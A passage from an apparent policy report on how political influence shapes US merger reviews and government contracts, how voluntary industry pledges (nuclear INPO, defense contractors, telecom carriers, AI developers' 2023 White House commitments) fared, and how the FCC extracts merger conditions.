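The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission reviews every large merger in the United States. Officials have 30 days to let it proceed or ask for more information, and they can end the wait early if they see no problem. *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2017) examines mergers between listed American companies from 1998 to 2010. It looks at whether the buyer or the target had its headquarters in the state or district of a member of the House or Senate judiciary committee, because the committees oversee both agencies.

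One study examined mergers that were likely to reduce competition. When the buyer's representative on the committee was more senior by one standard deviation, early clearance was 12.1 percent more likely, but the review was only 5.8 days shorter. When the target company was connected, hostile bids faced longer reviews with more obstacles, while friendly mergers went through more easily. This suggests that lawmakers were helping local companies get what they wanted. If they had mainly been protecting local jobs, they would have had reason to resist friendly takeovers as well.

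Connections to equally powerful committees with no authority over antitrust made no difference. ProMarket (2017), a University of Chicago blog, also reports that in the two years after a connected member left one of the judiciary committees, reviews for companies in that member's constituency became longer and their outcomes less favourable. The published version, *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (2020), reached the same overall conclusion. One weakness is that the researchers excluded mergers abandoned during review, some of which may have collapsed because the review was going badly.

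The researchers could not tell whether lawmakers pressed the agencies or officials guessed what lawmakers wanted. Lawmakers can press agencies because Congress controls their budgets and can call their leaders to hearings. Mehta and colleagues quote Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, who recalled that committee members "kept the heat on me" with calls, letters and threats to the agency's funding. An official with leverage over companies may therefore be under pressure from others, and a company can gain by influencing them instead of the official.

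Agencies often have to accept the lowest bid for a government contract, which leaves less room for favouritism at that stage, but officials regain discretion once the work has started. Brogaard, Denes and colleagues (2021), in *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts*, found that politically connected companies bid low and later negotiated better amounts, deadlines and incentives.

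To separate the effect of a political connection from other qualities of the company, the study looked at what happened around the sudden deaths and resignations of local politicians. A company does not choose when a politician dies, so this design is stronger than comparing donors with non-donors. Resignations are a little less convincing, because a politician may resign over a scandal that involves the companies in question.

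An earlier paper by the same team, *Political Influence and Government Investment* (2016), compared companies that had backed candidates in close elections. Those with political influence won more and larger contracts, faced weaker competition and had looser oversight. Ferris, Houston and Javakhadze's *It is a Sweetheart of a Deal* (2019) found that larger donors more often received four kinds of favourable contract terms.

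However, a changed contract does not prove favouritism. *Contractual Rigidity and Political Contestability* finds that government contracts are renegotiated more often than similar contracts between private companies, especially where elections are competitive. In its model, officials with strong political opponents have less freedom to depart from a contract informally, so they have to change it formally. The model explains why public contracts change often, but not why connected contractors did better than others.

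These studies measured money and contract terms, so they are evidence about favouritism rather than safety. Looser oversight could still be dangerous when the government is buying something hazardous.

### What a correlation can show about a deal

These researchers found that companies with political ties got better treatment, but they did not observe any agreement between an official and a company. Companies with ties also differ from others in many ways. For example, they may have better lawyers or operate in states that officials want to please. Fotak and colleagues repeated their tests without the industries that donate most and with adjustments for each state, and the main results held. Such tests can account only for the differences researchers have thought of.

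The cause can also run the other way, since a company that expects trouble from a regulator has more reason to seek political allies. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments*, a study of American electric utilities, starts from this idea and predicts that utilities will do less to win allies when their regulators are hard to sway or do not face reappointment soon. If so, some companies donate because they expect harsh treatment, and a simple comparison would underestimate what their donations achieve.

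Some researchers doubt that political donations achieve much. *Power Play*, a study of political giving by electric utilities, describes a long dispute between critics who think companies buy favourable policy and sceptics who think they get nothing for their money. The sceptics can ask why companies spend so little on politics if the returns are so high. Fotak and colleagues answer that giving is riskier than it looks, because backing the losing party can bring punishment.

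Even if donations affect approvals overall, we can infer little from that about a particular case. In the China tariff programme, a company that gave one standard deviation more than average to Republicans had roughly an 18.5 percent chance of approval, compared with 14.6 percent. If the donations caused the whole difference, about one in five of such companies' approvals depended on them. A critic who cited one donor's exemption as proof of a deal would therefore probably be wrong, although the system as a whole was biased.

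A regulator can be biased without any deal, as Gordon and Hafer's model of the nuclear utilities shows. Whether there was a bargain matters a great deal to a prosecutor, but someone living near a badly run plant faces the same risk whether the regulator took a favour or only wanted to avoid a fight.

These studies also leave out the safety concessions that officials obtained from companies without political connections, and count only the benefits that went to connected ones. The evidence on Chinese promotion rules comes closest to measuring those concessions, because it shows officials improving safety at companies they had been neglecting. The studies are therefore good evidence that discretion invites favouritism, but they cannot show how often officials use it to reduce a hazard.

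### The evidence on AI policy

There is much less evidence about AI. In 2024 Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts mostly feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, and 15 mentioned companies' power to set the agenda. They gave informed opinions about how capture might happen but did not measure it. The interviews came before the chip payments and the export order of 2025 and 2026, so they are mainly of historical interest.

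In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested one theory of capture, which holds that when agencies ask for public comments, companies overwhelm them with technical material that nobody else can match. They examined 2,664 substantial comments about AI that organizations and individuals had sent to ten federal agencies in 40 proceedings, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

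Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and government bodies 2.2 times. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual companies. Businesses were no more likely than other organizations to cite their own work. Tran and colleagues see little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

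The word "alone" is important because Tran and colleagues also say that companies have an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Their count of sources is also an imperfect measure of information, because an AI developer can describe how its own model behaves without citing anything, and officials may have no way to check. The study does not show what the agencies did with the comments. For rules in general, Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text.

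Public comments are also a poor source of evidence on discretionary leverage, because officials who use it usually act without inviting comments, as the Commerce Department did with its June order against Anthropic. The nearest equivalent to the tariff study would compare companies' donations with decisions on their export licences, but the law keeps licence applications confidential. Researchers can use public lobbying and donation records to see which AI companies are trying hardest to gain influence, but without the licensing decisions they cannot tell whether those efforts worked.

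There are also only a handful of frontier developers, whereas Fotak and colleagues studied thousands of decisions about many companies. Even with full records, a statistical study could not easily separate the effect of a developer's political ties from the effects of its other characteristics. Individual cases will probably remain the main evidence on AI for some time, and researchers will need to examine closely what officials asked for and what they got.

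## Promises companies made to avoid regulation

After an accident or a scandal, companies that expect new rules often promise to police themselves instead. Reactor owners, electric utilities, defense contractors, telephone carriers and AI developers have all done this, but only the reactor owners have a strong record of keeping their promises.

### Reactor owners after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The owners of other reactors expected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to become much stricter, and they knew a second accident might end their industry. Before the end of the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body they fund. They promised to let INPO inspect their plants and to correct the faults it found.

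INPO sends teams of experienced plant operators to watch how a plant's staff work, then rates the plant and gives the results to the company's chief executive. The reports are private, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to the involvement of these executives and to harsh criticism from peers. INPO also directs an academy that coordinates training at all US nuclear utilities, according to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

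Insurance gives the companies a reason to care about one another's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the law on liability for nuclear accidents, every reactor owner must pay what the NRC calls a retrospective premium if the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance of the plant where it happened. One careless company can therefore cost all the others money. The industry's mutual insurer also uses INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He is a blogger with a low opinion of the NRC, so his account may understate what the regulator contributed.

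A year after the accident, US reactors ran about 60 percent of the time. By 2010 they had been running more than 90 percent of the time for three years. This figure measures reliability and is only a rough guide to safety, although a plant with fewer breakdowns also has fewer chances for one to turn into an accident. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees describes an extraordinary change in the industry's safety standards and management and credits self-regulation with much of it.

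INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979 and owners earn more when their plants keep running. In the American Nuclear Society's interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, an INPO executive gave utility staff most of the credit.

The NRC's power also mattered when persuasion failed. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. The owner changed only after the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant in March 1987. The owner then replaced its senior managers. Claims Journal says that federal authority is not what makes INPO work, which may be true of most plants but not of Peach Bottom.

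Gordon and Hafer found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission monitored plants less when their owners were large political donors. This suggests that a private inspector may be useful where the public one is reluctant to confront a company.

INPO has outlasted the crisis that produced it by more than four decades. In May 2026 the government published *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), an account of American nuclear safety that the NRC and INPO prepared together for other countries to review. The main drawback of the arrangement is that plant ratings are secret. Privacy probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, but people who live near a plant cannot read its rating.

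### Electric utilities and Climate Challenge

Other electricity companies made a weaker promise in the 1990s. They volunteered to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions under Climate Challenge, a program that the US Department of Energy ran with the utilities. The threat of a law limiting emissions was distant. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries alone.

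*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) found that utilities that joined a voluntary program early were more likely to make real changes, while those that joined later were more likely to cooperate in name only. The early joiners were under more political pressure in their home states and depended more on regulators. Overall, participants did not reduce their emissions more than nonparticipants.

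Early joiners may have planned their reductions before they signed, in which case the program credited them for something they would have done anyway. Even so, the late joiners behaved as one would expect from the pollution models. Dawson and Segerson's example showed how a company can gain by leaving the work to others, and Climate Challenge let a company do so while still calling itself a participant. An INPO member can't do this as easily, because inspectors visit its plants and tell its chief executive what they find.

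### Defense contractors after the procurement scandals

By the mid-1980s, stories of contractors overcharging the Pentagon for spare parts had caused public anger and many audits. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Under the Gun* counted 68,000 by the department's inspector general since 1981. The article argued that the public had exaggerated the problem, because overpriced parts were only a fraction of one percent of the defense budget. Contractors still faced prosecution, exclusion from government work and the prospect of stricter laws.

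Ronald Reagan appointed the President's Blue Ribbon Commission on Defense Management, led by David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard. In its interim report in February 1986, the commission pointed to the limits of federal regulation and suggested that companies govern themselves. That spring, according to ITCILO's *Defense Industry Initiative on Business Ethics And Conduct*, representatives of 18 contractors drafted six principles. The commission then included the text of the principles in *Conduct and Accountability* (1986), part of its final report.

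Companies that signed the Defense Industry Initiative promised to adopt a code of ethics, train their employees in it, and report their own violations of procurement law to the government. They did not agree on a common standard of conduct, and the initiative had no inspectors like INPO's. It is hard to measure whether a code of ethics changes behavior, but the government could count how often companies reported themselves.

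In July 1986 the Pentagon opened a program to receive these reports. A company that came forward could expect to pay less than the triple damages the law allowed, and officials would not suspend it from contracts until they had investigated. GAO's *DOD Procurement* (1996), a study by the auditing arm of Congress, found that only 138 of the more than 32,000 contractors doing business with the Pentagon had used the program by September 1994, making 325 disclosures in all. Annual disclosures rose to 58 in 1988 and had fallen to 25 by 1994.

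The biggest contractors took the promise more seriously than the rest, since 48 of the top 100 made 222 of the disclosures. But the government recovered only modest sums. The Pentagon said it had recovered $290 million, which GAO thought was too high because it included $75 million that one contractor had billed too early and that the Pentagon later paid in full. In 52 of the 129 closed cases, the government recovered nothing.

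Some contractors later said that disclosures fell because better training and controls had left less fraud to report. GAO found no data that explained the fall. It found that whistleblower lawsuits over defense fraud rose in the same years, which makes the contractors' explanation harder to accept, although the lawsuits may also have risen because Congress increased whistleblowers' share of the money in 1986.

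By 2008 the program was receiving fewer than ten disclosures a year, according to *The Federal Acquisition Regulation Mandatory Disclosure Rule Program* (Miller, 2012). Miller was the inspector general of the agency that buys goods and services for much of the government. He also writes that contractors for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, rarely reported fraud under a voluntary scheme, so in 2004 the office's contracts began requiring them to report it. Officials there said this helped them prevent and detect fraud.

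The government made disclosure compulsory for all its contractors in December 2008. A company whose senior people knowingly keep quiet about credible evidence of fraud now risks suspension (temporary exclusion from government contracts) or debarment (exclusion for a fixed term). In the Federal Register notice explaining the rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2007-006, Contractor Business Ethics Compliance Program* (2008), officials wrote that contractors had largely ignored the voluntary policy for ten years. Seventeen commenters on the first draft wanted to keep disclosure voluntary. Several said nobody had shown that the old system was failing.

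Contractors then made 73 disclosures to the Pentagon in the six months from October 2009, according to the watchdog group POGO (2011). That is at least seven times the number the voluntary program had been receiving each year. The comparison isn't exact, because the new rule covered more kinds of misconduct, and many early reports concerned trivial billing errors. POGO also complained that the government published almost nothing about the results. The increase shows that contractors had known about problems they were not reporting, though it doesn't prove that they now commit less fraud.

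The initiative probably did have some effect. When officials made codes of ethics and internal controls compulsory, they noted that many companies had already paid for them. It may also have helped contractors avoid a stricter rule for two decades. A Pentagon proposal for compulsory disclosure failed in 1986, and Defense Secretary Richard Cheney later withdrew a rule on contractors' codes because he thought codes had to be voluntary to mean anything. The compulsory version has lasted. Taft's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Has Begun*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 rewrite of federal purchasing rules, reports that the government kept the duty to disclose and made its wording clearer.

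### Telephone carriers after Salt Typhoon

In 2024 US officials discovered that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had broken into American telephone and internet networks. GRC Report's *FCC Backs Away from Earlier Cybersecurity Mandate* reports that at least eight companies were affected. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks against such intruders. It based the ruling on a 1994 law that requires carriers to make wiretapping possible for the police. It also proposed requiring carriers to draw up security plans.

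In February, the carriers' trade associations asked the FCC to reconsider. Over the following months, the companies told the commission they were voluntarily fixing known software flaws faster, restricting access to their systems, searching for intruders and sharing more information with one another and the government.

On November 20, 2025, the FCC voted 2 to 1 to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. The FCC (2025) said it did so because the ruling had misread the 1994 law and was ineffective, and because months of discussions had shown that the carriers had strengthened their security. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the trade associations welcomed the vote, saying it left carriers free to respond quickly to new threats.

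Anna Gomez, the commissioner who voted against, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the hack had shown "just how few incentives exist" to make companies fix the weaknesses that let the hackers in. She argued that the FCC was abandoning the only enforceable measure it had put forward.

The majority's legal argument is a serious one. A law about wiretaps is a narrow basis for general security rules, and a court might have struck the ruling down. But that is a reason to look for better authority, and it does not show that the voluntary steps were enough. The carriers also took at least some of these steps while they faced the ruling and the proposed rule. The FCC then removed that pressure and relied on the carriers to continue. They may well do so, since they have their own reasons to keep spies out of their networks, but they had those same reasons when Salt Typhoon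 got in.

Promises of this kind are also hard to check. "Accelerated patching" commits carriers to no deadline. Senator Maria Cantwell demanded answers about the hack from AT&T and Verizon in June 2025, and in August the FBI warned that the campaign had reached 80 countries, according to a later FCC document. In the year since the vote, the main public evidence has still been the trade associations' assurances that they are working closely with the government. No public outside test has shown whether the carriers closed the gaps.

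### AI developers and the White House

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to make eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to reward outsiders who reported flaws, and to mark audio and images made with AI. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who stole them could run the model without its owner's safeguards.

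The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The threat of government action was vague. The White House said it would "take decisive action" to keep Americans safe, and Congress was discussing AI laws, but no company faced a definite penalty for refusing to sign or for breaking its commitments. The government also assigned no one to check whether companies kept them.

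Two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 short statements taken word for word from the text. They then looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had done what the statements said, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every item as 1 or 0. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

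The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13, though it had signed less than six months before the cutoff. As in Climate Challenge, early signers did better, with the July 2023 group averaging 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing.

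Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The study reports an average score of 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, apparently because it gives the software company Palantir zero in the first and full marks in the second. Both averages are very low for a commitment so important to national security. Companies averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

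Some of the high scores mean little. The average for marking AI-made content was 92 percent, but half the companies made no audio or image models and received the points automatically. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell the models. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

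Low scores can also mislead, because the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have kept a promise without saying so. This is especially likely for security, where publishing details could help a thief. Outsiders could inspect a company's security in private, as INPO's teams do at nuclear plants, but the White House did not arrange for that.

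Even an accurate score would not show whether the commitments changed what the companies did, because Wang and colleagues could not know what the companies would have done without them. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, saying what they did about each one and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments were never undone. They were meant to last until regulation replaced them, so they still apply on paper, but the officials who obtained them have left, and no office ever had the task of enforcing them. The grading ended three weeks before Trump took office, so it can't show whether companies became less careful afterwards. The government's testing of new models in 2026 rests on other agreements and orders.

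### What separated the promises that held

Defense contractors faced prosecution and triple damages in 1986, a stronger threat than any AI company faced in 2023, but they still reported little of the fraud they found. The threat probably gave them a reason to sign the initiative but not to keep its hardest promise, which was to report their own fraud. A company that found fraud in its accounts could confess and pay, or stay silent and probably escape punishment. Companies did not risk losing contracts for staying silent until the 2008 rule.

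From the beginning, reactor owners faced consequences for breaking their promise. A poor INPO rating embarrassed a chief executive in front of his peers and could raise the company's premiums, and the NRC could close the plant. The insurance arrangements did not depend on who was president, but a vote of three commissioners removed the rule backing the carriers' promises within a year.

Reactor owners also knew more about one another's conduct than AI companies or carriers did. INPO's staff understood the work and could walk into the control room, while Wang and colleagues had to rely on what AI companies chose to publish, and the FCC relied largely on discussions with the carriers. The public couldn't see INPO's findings, yet the nuclear promise held, so a promise can work without publicity as long as someone with the power to act on bad news receives it.

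The nuclear example may be difficult to copy. In the 1980s most reactor owners were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they lost little by sharing their mistakes. They also had good reason to believe that an accident at any plant would hurt them all. AI developers compete fiercely, and a flaw in one company's model can help its rivals. Until they share the cost of one another's failures, perhaps through insurance or liability law, they will have much less reason to inspect one another.

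## Merger approval and antitrust settlements

The companies in the previous section made promises to avoid laws that might never have passed. Companies that want to merge face a more definite threat, because officials can hold up a signed deal. Delay costs the companies money, and the merger contract usually sets a date after which either side can withdraw. Officials know that date and can ask for more as it approaches.

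### Why the FCC can ask for so much

To stop an ordinary merger, the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission has to persuade a judge that it would substantially reduce competition. When the companies hold communications licences, they also need the FCC's consent, and they must show that transferring the licences serves the "public interest, convenience and necessity". The Congressional Research Service's *Merger Review Authority of the Federal Communications Commission* (2009) explains that a merger that left competition unchanged would probably pass antitrust review but could still fail at the FCC.

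The FCC has no legal deadline for deciding on a merger. It aims to finish within 180 days, but it took 412 days to decide on the merger of the satellite radio companies XM and Sirius. If it has doubts, it can send the application to an administrative law judge for a hearing. Next TV's *FCC's Standard General-Tegna Merger Designation Could Prompt Constitutional Challenge* calls the resulting delay a frequent "death knell for deals". Companies that abandon a merger before the hearing have no final decision to challenge in court.

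Most companies therefore negotiate. Randolph May, a communications scholar quoted by the Cato Institute, says the FCC withholds approval until the companies propose conditions it has "telegraphed in closed door negotiations". The FCC then writes the conditions into its approval as voluntary commitments. The law firm Cooley's note *D.C. Circuit Casts Doubt on FCC's Authority to Impose Merger Conditions* (2020) explains that the companies usually cannot later challenge the conditions because they volunteered them.

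Outsiders have occasionally succeeded in challenging merger conditions. In 2016 the FCC approved the cable company Charter's purchase of Time Warner Cable on several conditions, including that Charter offer cheap broadband to poor households. Some Charter customers and a conservative advocacy group sued, arguing that the conditions raised prices. In 2020 a federal appeals court annulled two of the conditions, including the one on cheap broadband, but only because the FCC, by then under new leadership, had declined to defend them. The judges also noted that cheap broadband did not address any harm from the merger.

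### AT&T's promise on net neutrality

In 2006 AT&T, the largest American telephone company, wanted to complete its $86 billion purchase of BellSouth, the third largest, by the end of the year. The Justice Department cleared the deal in October without conditions. Republicans had a one-seat majority at the FCC, but one of them stayed out of the case because he had worked for an association that opposed the merger. This gave the two Democrats, Michael Copps and Jonathan Adelstein, the power to block approval.

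AT&T sent the FCC a long list of commitments on December 28, and the FCC approved the merger the next day. The most important commitment was to net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should treat all traffic alike. According to Free Press' *Net Neutrality Saved in AT&T Merger*, AT&T pledged for at least two years not to sell any service that "privileges, degrades or prioritizes" data based on its source. The Los Angeles Times' *FCC clears AT&T merger* reports that AT&T and other providers had successfully lobbied Congress against such a rule that year.

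The two Democrats had a reasonable argument, since the merger gave AT&T a third of the nation's landlines and a larger provider has more power over websites that need to reach its customers. The FCC's chairman, Kevin Martin, and his Republican colleague Deborah Taylor Tate replied that the terms had "very little to do with the merger at hand". In AT&T's covering letter, *Notice of Ex Parte Communication*, Quinn (2006) complained that opponents were demanding concessions "they were unable to obtain from Congress".

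Other terms varied in how closely they related to the merger. The FCC (2006) found that the deal would probably harm competition in a small number of buildings where only AT&T and BellSouth had direct connections, and AT&T agreed to divest assets to address this. AT&T also made a commitment unrelated to competition, agreeing to bring 3,000 outsourced jobs back to the United States, at least 200 of them to the New Orleans area.

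One commitment did concern safety. Less than two years after Hurricane Katrina, AT&T promised to make its disaster recovery equipment and staff available in BellSouth's territory by June 2007. The promise was specific, but it probably cost AT&T little because the company already had the equipment and staff.

Most of the commitments expired automatically after 42 months. Tim Wu, whose later defense of agency threats appears above, said in 2006 that the net neutrality promise would "set the rules of the game going forward". The promise lapsed at the end of 2008. The FCC adopted a general rule two years later, and a court struck down its main parts in 2014. The concession that the two commissioners won from one company did not settle the question for the industry.

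### Comcast's cheap broadband

When the cable company Comcast announced in December 2009 that it would take over NBCUniversal, it published nine commitments to the public. Three consumer groups found none of them meaningful, according to Free Press' *Comcast's Hollow 'Public Interest' Commitments*. The FCC wanted more, and it approved the deal in January 2011 on conditions that included a new program for poor households, which Comcast named Internet Essentials. For at least three school years, Comcast had to offer families with a child who qualified for free school lunches broadband for $9.95 a month, computers for less than $150 and training.

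Researchers have measured the program's effects, which is rare for a merger condition. In *Wired and Hired*, Zuo (2021) compared poor families with and without a school-age child, in areas with and without Comcast service, before and after the program began. He estimated that the program raised an eligible adult's chance of having a job by nearly one percentage point and raised incomes by more than 1 percent, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Expanding broadband access* (2021). Each household that enrolled gained about $2,202, over four times what the service cost to provide.

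In *Increasing Low-Income Broadband Adoption Through Private Incentives* (2020), Rosston and Wallsten estimated that about 66 percent of subscribers would not otherwise have had broadband, while the others switched from competitors or would have subscribed anyway. They found no evidence that the cheap computers or the training helped. Rosston had consulted for Comcast on mergers and Comcast supports Wallsten's institute, but Zuo's results are consistent with theirs.

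Comcast kept the program going after the three years were up and opened it to more families. By 2018 it had connected 1.5 million households. The condition was specific, outsiders could check it, and the program continued after the FCC's leverage ended. The condition served a purpose that Congress had given the FCC, but it was not a safety concession, since a lack of broadband is not a hazard that Comcast created.

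Comcast's staff had developed the plan for cheap broadband for poor families before the merger, but its chief lobbyist, David Cohen, told them to wait. Techdirt's *Comcast Lobbyist Admits To Holding Internet Service For The Poor Hostage* (2012) quotes his explanation that it might be "the type of voluntary commitment that would be attractive to the chairman". Poor families may therefore have got cheap broadband later because the FCC was known to reward such offers. A company that expects to bargain over safety would have a similar reason to delay a safety measure it was ready to adopt.

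### Diversity programs and news coverage in 2025

Brendan Carr, whom President Trump named FCC chairman in January 2025, used merger approval to end diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs at the companies he regulated. In February he warned Verizon that its program conflicted with the administration's directives. Verizon was awaiting approval to buy the broadband company Frontier for $20 billion, including debt. *Verizon wins FCC approval for $9.6-billion Frontier acquisition* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that Carr had threatened to block mergers by companies that kept what he called "invidious" practices.

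Verizon wrote to Carr on May 15 that it was ending its DEI policies, and a day later one of the FCC's bureaus approved its purchase of Frontier without a vote of the commissioners. Commissioner Anna Gomez objected to this and called the pressure on companies "sinister", according to Communications Daily's *Gomez Criticizes FCC Order Approving Verizon/Frontier* (2025).

Carr considered diversity programs discriminatory, and the FCC does have rules against job discrimination by the companies it licenses. But if Verizon was breaking those rules, the FCC could have brought a case against it whether or not it wanted to merge. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves $20 Billion Verizon–Frontier Merger* reports that the FCC's order found the merger "unlikely to result in competitive harms", so the diversity terms were not a remedy for harm caused by the merger.

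The FCC also obtained terms more closely related to the merger. Verizon agreed to finish extending Frontier's fiber network to 10 million homes by 2026, which Frontier had said it could not afford to do alone. TV Technology's *FCC OKs Verizon-Frontier Merger After Telco Backs Down on DEI* reports that Verizon also promised better conditions for tower and telecom crews. Because climbing towers is dangerous, this may have improved safety somewhat.

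It is hard to tell how much the diversity promise changed Verizon's practices. Verizon removed its DEI web page and eliminated its DEI teams and jobs. But California also had to approve the purchase, and its rules encourage utilities to buy from diverse suppliers. Verizon told the state's regulator that its letter to Carr was consistent with those rules.

Other companies followed. On July 8, while awaiting approval for two purchases, including most of U.S. Cellular's wireless business for $4.4 billion, T-Mobile wrote to Carr that it was ending all its DEI programs (Fortune, 2025). The FCC approved both purchases within days.

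Paramount, which owns the CBS television network, had cut back its diversity goals in February, but in mid-July it was still waiting for the FCC to approve its $8 billion merger with Skydance, a film studio. Trump had sued CBS over its editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in the 2024 election. On July 1 Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle the suit, mostly for his future presidential library. Skydance then promised the FCC that the new company would have no DEI programs, would air a range of viewpoints and would employ an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias. The FCC approved the merger on July 24 by two votes to one, with Gomez voting against it.

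Paramount said the lawsuit was unrelated to the merger, and no public evidence proves an agreement. The order of events still gives Trump's critics grounds for suspicion, because he gained from a company that needed a decision from an agency run by his appointee. The terms on news coverage also raise questions about coerced speech, which a later section discusses. Those terms did not reduce any hazard to viewers in the ordinary sense, though Carr would say that biased news harms the public.

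### Security agreements with foreign-owned carriers

The FCC has used the same licensing power to obtain security measures when a foreign company wants to own an American carrier. It refers these applications to the Justice Department, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, a group known as Team Telecom. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases more generally. Both groups can ask a company to sign a security agreement before they let a deal proceed.

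In 2013 the Japanese company SoftBank bought most of Sprint for $21.6 billion. Officials were worried about Chinese equipment in the network of Clearwire, a company that Sprint was also acquiring. SoftBank and Sprint agreed to let the government approve a security director on Sprint's board, vet some of Sprint's equipment suppliers, and order Sprint to remove certain equipment from Clearwire's network by the end of 2016. These terms addressed the risk the reviewing departments exist to control, and an outsider with access could verify compliance with each one.

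T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed a similar agreement in 2018 so that it could buy Sprint. In August 2024 CFIUS announced that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million for breaking the agreement, the largest penalty in the committee's history. The committee found that in 2020 and 2021 T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and had been slow to report some incidents. T-Mobile said that technical problems during its merger with Sprint had affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, and that the data had never left the law enforcement community.

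T-Mobile's $60 million fine was small for a company with about $80 billion in yearly revenue, and the public learned of the breach three years late. But T-Mobile had signed definite obligations, and officials were still enforcing them six years after the deal they had threatened to block. The voluntary promises that carriers made after Salt Typhoon gave the FCC nothing it could enforce with a fine.

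The government has also used such agreements to secure access for surveillance. In 2003 Global Crossing, which ran a worldwide network of undersea cables, needed permission to sell a controlling stake to a Singaporean company. It agreed to keep an operations center in the United States that officials could visit with 30 minutes' notice. Government-screened American citizens were to handle surveillance requests and keep them secret, often even from the company's directors.

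Officials had a serious reason for this, since a foreign owner could otherwise learn whom American agencies were watching. The access fit the purpose of a national security review, but it did not protect the company's customers and may have exposed them to new risks, because surveillance systems attract spies. In 2024 the Salt Typhoon hackers copied some of the information that American carriers had gathered under court orders. Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that an AI regulator could press developers to help intelligence agencies, and the Global Crossing agreement is a precedent for such pressure.

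### The ITT affair and the Tunney Act

A judge must approve antitrust settlements that the Justice Department files in court, a safeguard that FCC conditions and security agreements lack. Congress created this requirement after a scandal over a 1971 settlement with International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), a large conglomerate. The department let ITT keep the Hartford Fire Insurance Company on condition that it sell several smaller businesses. The following year, while senators were considering Richard Kleindienst for attorney general, a newspaper columnist published a memo attributed to an ITT lobbyist. The memo linked the settlement to money that ITT had offered for the 1972 Republican convention.

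Kleindienst, who had worked on the case, told the senators that the White House had not interfered, but President Nixon had telephoned him in April 1971 and ordered him to drop an appeal in one of the ITT cases. Kleindienst pleaded guilty in 1974 to failing to testify fully. Nobody proved that ITT had bought the settlement, and the department also had ordinary reasons to settle, including the risk of losing in court.

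The Tunney Act of 1974 tried to make antitrust settlements more open. The government must publish a proposed settlement, explain the alternatives it considered, and take public comments for 60 days. The company must disclose its contacts with federal officials about the settlement, except those its lawyers in the case had alone with the Justice Department. The judge decides whether the settlement is in the public interest.

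Courts interpreted this duty narrowly. In 1995 an appeals court reviewing a settlement with Microsoft suggested that judges should reject only settlements that made a "mockery of the judicial function". Congress amended the law in 2004 to make clear that judges could do more. But the law has a larger gap, because the department can drop a case without asking the judge, and the law does not apply when the department decides not to sue.

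### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

The settlement over Hewlett Packard Enterprise's (HPE) $14 billion purchase of Juniper Networks was a revealing test of the Tunney Act. The two companies were the second- and third-largest sellers of wireless networks to large American organizations, and together with Cisco, the market leader, they had over 70 percent of sales. The Justice Department sued in January 2025 to stop the purchase, then settled on June 27, less than two weeks before the trial was due to begin.

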